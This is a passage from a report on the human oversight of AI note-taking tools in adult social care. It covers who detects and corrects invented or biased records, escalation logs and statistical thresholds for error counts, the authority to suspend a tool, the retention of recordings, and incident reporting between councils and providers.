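| Error | Best placed to detect it | Able to correct it | What has to pass between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The practitioner who was there, or the client | The practitioner corrects the record; organisational governance and the provider correct the tool | The false passage, the first draft, the recording and the model version |
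| Omission | The practitioner soon after the meeting; compliance staff with the recording | The practitioner restores the fact; organisational governance changes the template | What was missing, and how often similar facts go missing |
| Bias against a group | Organisational governance, or a state regulator that can pool cases | Organisational governance and the provider; practitioners reassess the people affected | Error counts by group going up; a list of affected cases coming down |
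| Wrong rule | Practitioners who keep seeing unreasonable results, and whoever counts their objections | Whoever made the rule, which may be a board, a ministry or parliament | Each disagreement, with a written reason |
| Unsuitable use | Organisational governance before purchase; outside reviewers | Organisational governance withdraws the tool; some state regulators can order it to stop | The intended use, local test results and the justification for buying it |

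In the first two rows, the person who detects the error can also correct the case in front of her, but she can't stop the error from happening again. In the other rows, nothing changes until somebody sends information to another layer, so an organisation with good people at every layer can still leave an error in place for years.

Information also has to be passed back down to practitioners. Suppose the council's compliance staff find that the note-taker has been understating women's needs, and the provider fixes the fault. The next month's assessments will be better, but women assessed last year will still have too little care unless someone gives their social workers a list of names and the time to visit them.

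A wrong rule is the easiest kind of error to mistake for something else. Staff at Peterborough council built an AI assistant, called Hey Geraldine, from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, it has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time. If a similar assistant gave out-of-date advice about who qualifies for a stairlift, every worker who asked would get the same wrong answer. A worker who doubted it and checked with a colleague might hear the same answer and take it as independent confirmation, not realising that the colleague had asked the same assistant.

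### Escalation

Escalation means passing a problem to someone with a power that the current layer lacks. A useful procedure specifies what a worker has to report, who receives the report, how soon that person must act, and how the worker finds out what happened. The last part is easy to forget, but workers who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

Suppose three social workers delete the same false phrase about suicidal thoughts in one week. They have different supervisors, so each supervisor hears about only one odd draft and has no reason to be alarmed. If all three reports go into a common log that one named person reads every week, she will see the match within days.

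The council also needs a rule for deciding when the count is abnormal. Its social workers catch about 21 consequential errors in an ordinary month. If errors occur at random and the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, as statisticians usually assume, the count would exceed 30 in about 2.4 per cent of ordinary months, or roughly once in three and a half years. If a new version of the model doubled the error rate and social workers still caught 70 per cent, the average would rise to 42, and the count would have about a 97 per cent chance of exceeding 30 in the first month. A count above 30 is therefore a sensible point at which to call in the provider.

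A very low count should worry the council too. Twelve or fewer catches would occur by chance in only about 2.5 per cent of ordinary months. If social workers had become less careful and were catching only 40 per cent of errors, the average would be 12, and the council would have a better than even chance of seeing a count that low in any given month. The tool might also have improved. The log can't show which has happened, so the director shouldn't treat a low count as good news until someone has compared a batch of signed records with their recordings.

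Some errors are serious enough to act on before anyone knows how common they are. For example, one invented allegation of abuse in a signed record would justify an immediate search for others like it.

### Authority to stop

Each layer needs a way to stop the harm it can see. A social worker should be able to throw away a draft and write her own without asking anyone. A supervisor should be able to suspend the tool for her team for a few days, for instance when drafts about family meetings keep attributing remarks to the wrong person. Suspending it across the council would mean doing a thousand assessments a month without it, so it makes sense to give that power to one named officer and a deputy. In Australia, the people who saw the wrong results could not override them, and only people far from the cases had the power to do so.

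Suspending the tool should be easier than restarting it. If the officer needs the agreement of a committee that meets every six weeks, the council could sign about 1,400 more assessments before suspending the tool. One person could have the authority to suspend it, while restarting it could require a second person to confirm that someone has found and fixed the fault. False alarms would waste some time, which seems acceptable if the council keeps the suspensions short. But if the tool is suspended every month, soon nobody will be willing to report a problem with it.

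The power to stop a tool also has to work in practice. One of the British documents Yorke analysed, a testing framework, recommends testing override mechanisms and the triggers for handing work over to people, and checking whether non-technical users can spot invented or biased output. A council could test its override by switching the note-taker off for a day without warning. If social workers have to cancel half their visits, the officer's authority to stop the tool is another pseudo-option.

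### Time and recordings

The simplest way for managers to protect practitioners' checking time is to count it as part of the assessment when setting caseloads. They can find out how much time to allow by watching a few practitioners check drafts.

Protected time can become a formality, though. If a rule required every draft to stay open on the screen for ten minutes, social workers could comply without reading it. It would be better to give them a task that requires reading, such as choosing the three facts in the draft that would matter most if they were wrong and checking them against the recording.

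Recordings are harder, because people have good reason not to want a permanent copy of a conversation about their health or their children. A council needs recordings both to find patterns and to investigate complaints, and these call for different rules. A random sample is enough to find patterns, so the council could keep 100 of each month's 1,000 recordings for a year, with consent, and delete the rest sooner. But that would give Mrs Khan's daughter only a one in ten chance of finding her mother's recording when she complained eight months later.

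Prompting clients to complain earlier would help more. The council could send every client the finished assessment within a fortnight, with a note saying that AI had drafted it and that the recording would be kept for another 75 days. That would have let Mrs Khan or her daughter object while the recording was still available to check. The council would keep a recording for longer only if somebody disputed the assessment. Some clients couldn't read the assessment or wouldn't want to, so this method would work better for people with an interested relative.

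### Incident reports that leave the organisation

Councils and providers also need to agree how to report faults to each other. This issue has come up in South Korea, where the government is developing an AI caregiver to watch over older and disabled people around the clock. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved* reports that the published request for proposals doesn't divide legal liability among the developer, the service operator, the care workers and the local government. A national centre to monitor errors is not due until 2028. The official in charge regards liability as a matter for legislation and the courts, because each failure has a different cause.

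That may be right about who pays compensation, but the parties can agree much earlier on who has to tell whom about a failure. The same article describes British guidelines from October 2026 for buyers of telecare, such as alarms for older people at home. The guidelines say that suppliers should look for faults and alert care providers without waiting for a complaint, and that buyers should settle each party's role in handling failures, starting at the bidding stage. They weren't written for AI, but a council could put the same terms into a contract for an AI note-taker. It could add that the supplier must tell every customer when one of them reports a serious error.

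A useful incident report would include the false or missing passage, the source that contradicts it, the product and model version, and what the staff did next. Yorke proposes that organisations also keep a short assurance record, giving the intended use, the version tested, the review rule, the person responsible and what would trigger further action. With both documents, an investigator could compare what the tool did with what the council expected of it. Nobody has yet tested whether such records improve oversight.

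England has the beginnings of a national route for this information. SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) comes from work that the Department of Health and Social Care funds to identify, analyse and escalate emerging AI risks in adult care. So far the work draws on interviews and a group session, which are useful for learning what worries people but poorly suited to counting problems. A national log would give better counts, and it could include the errors that social workers delete, which never lead to complaints.
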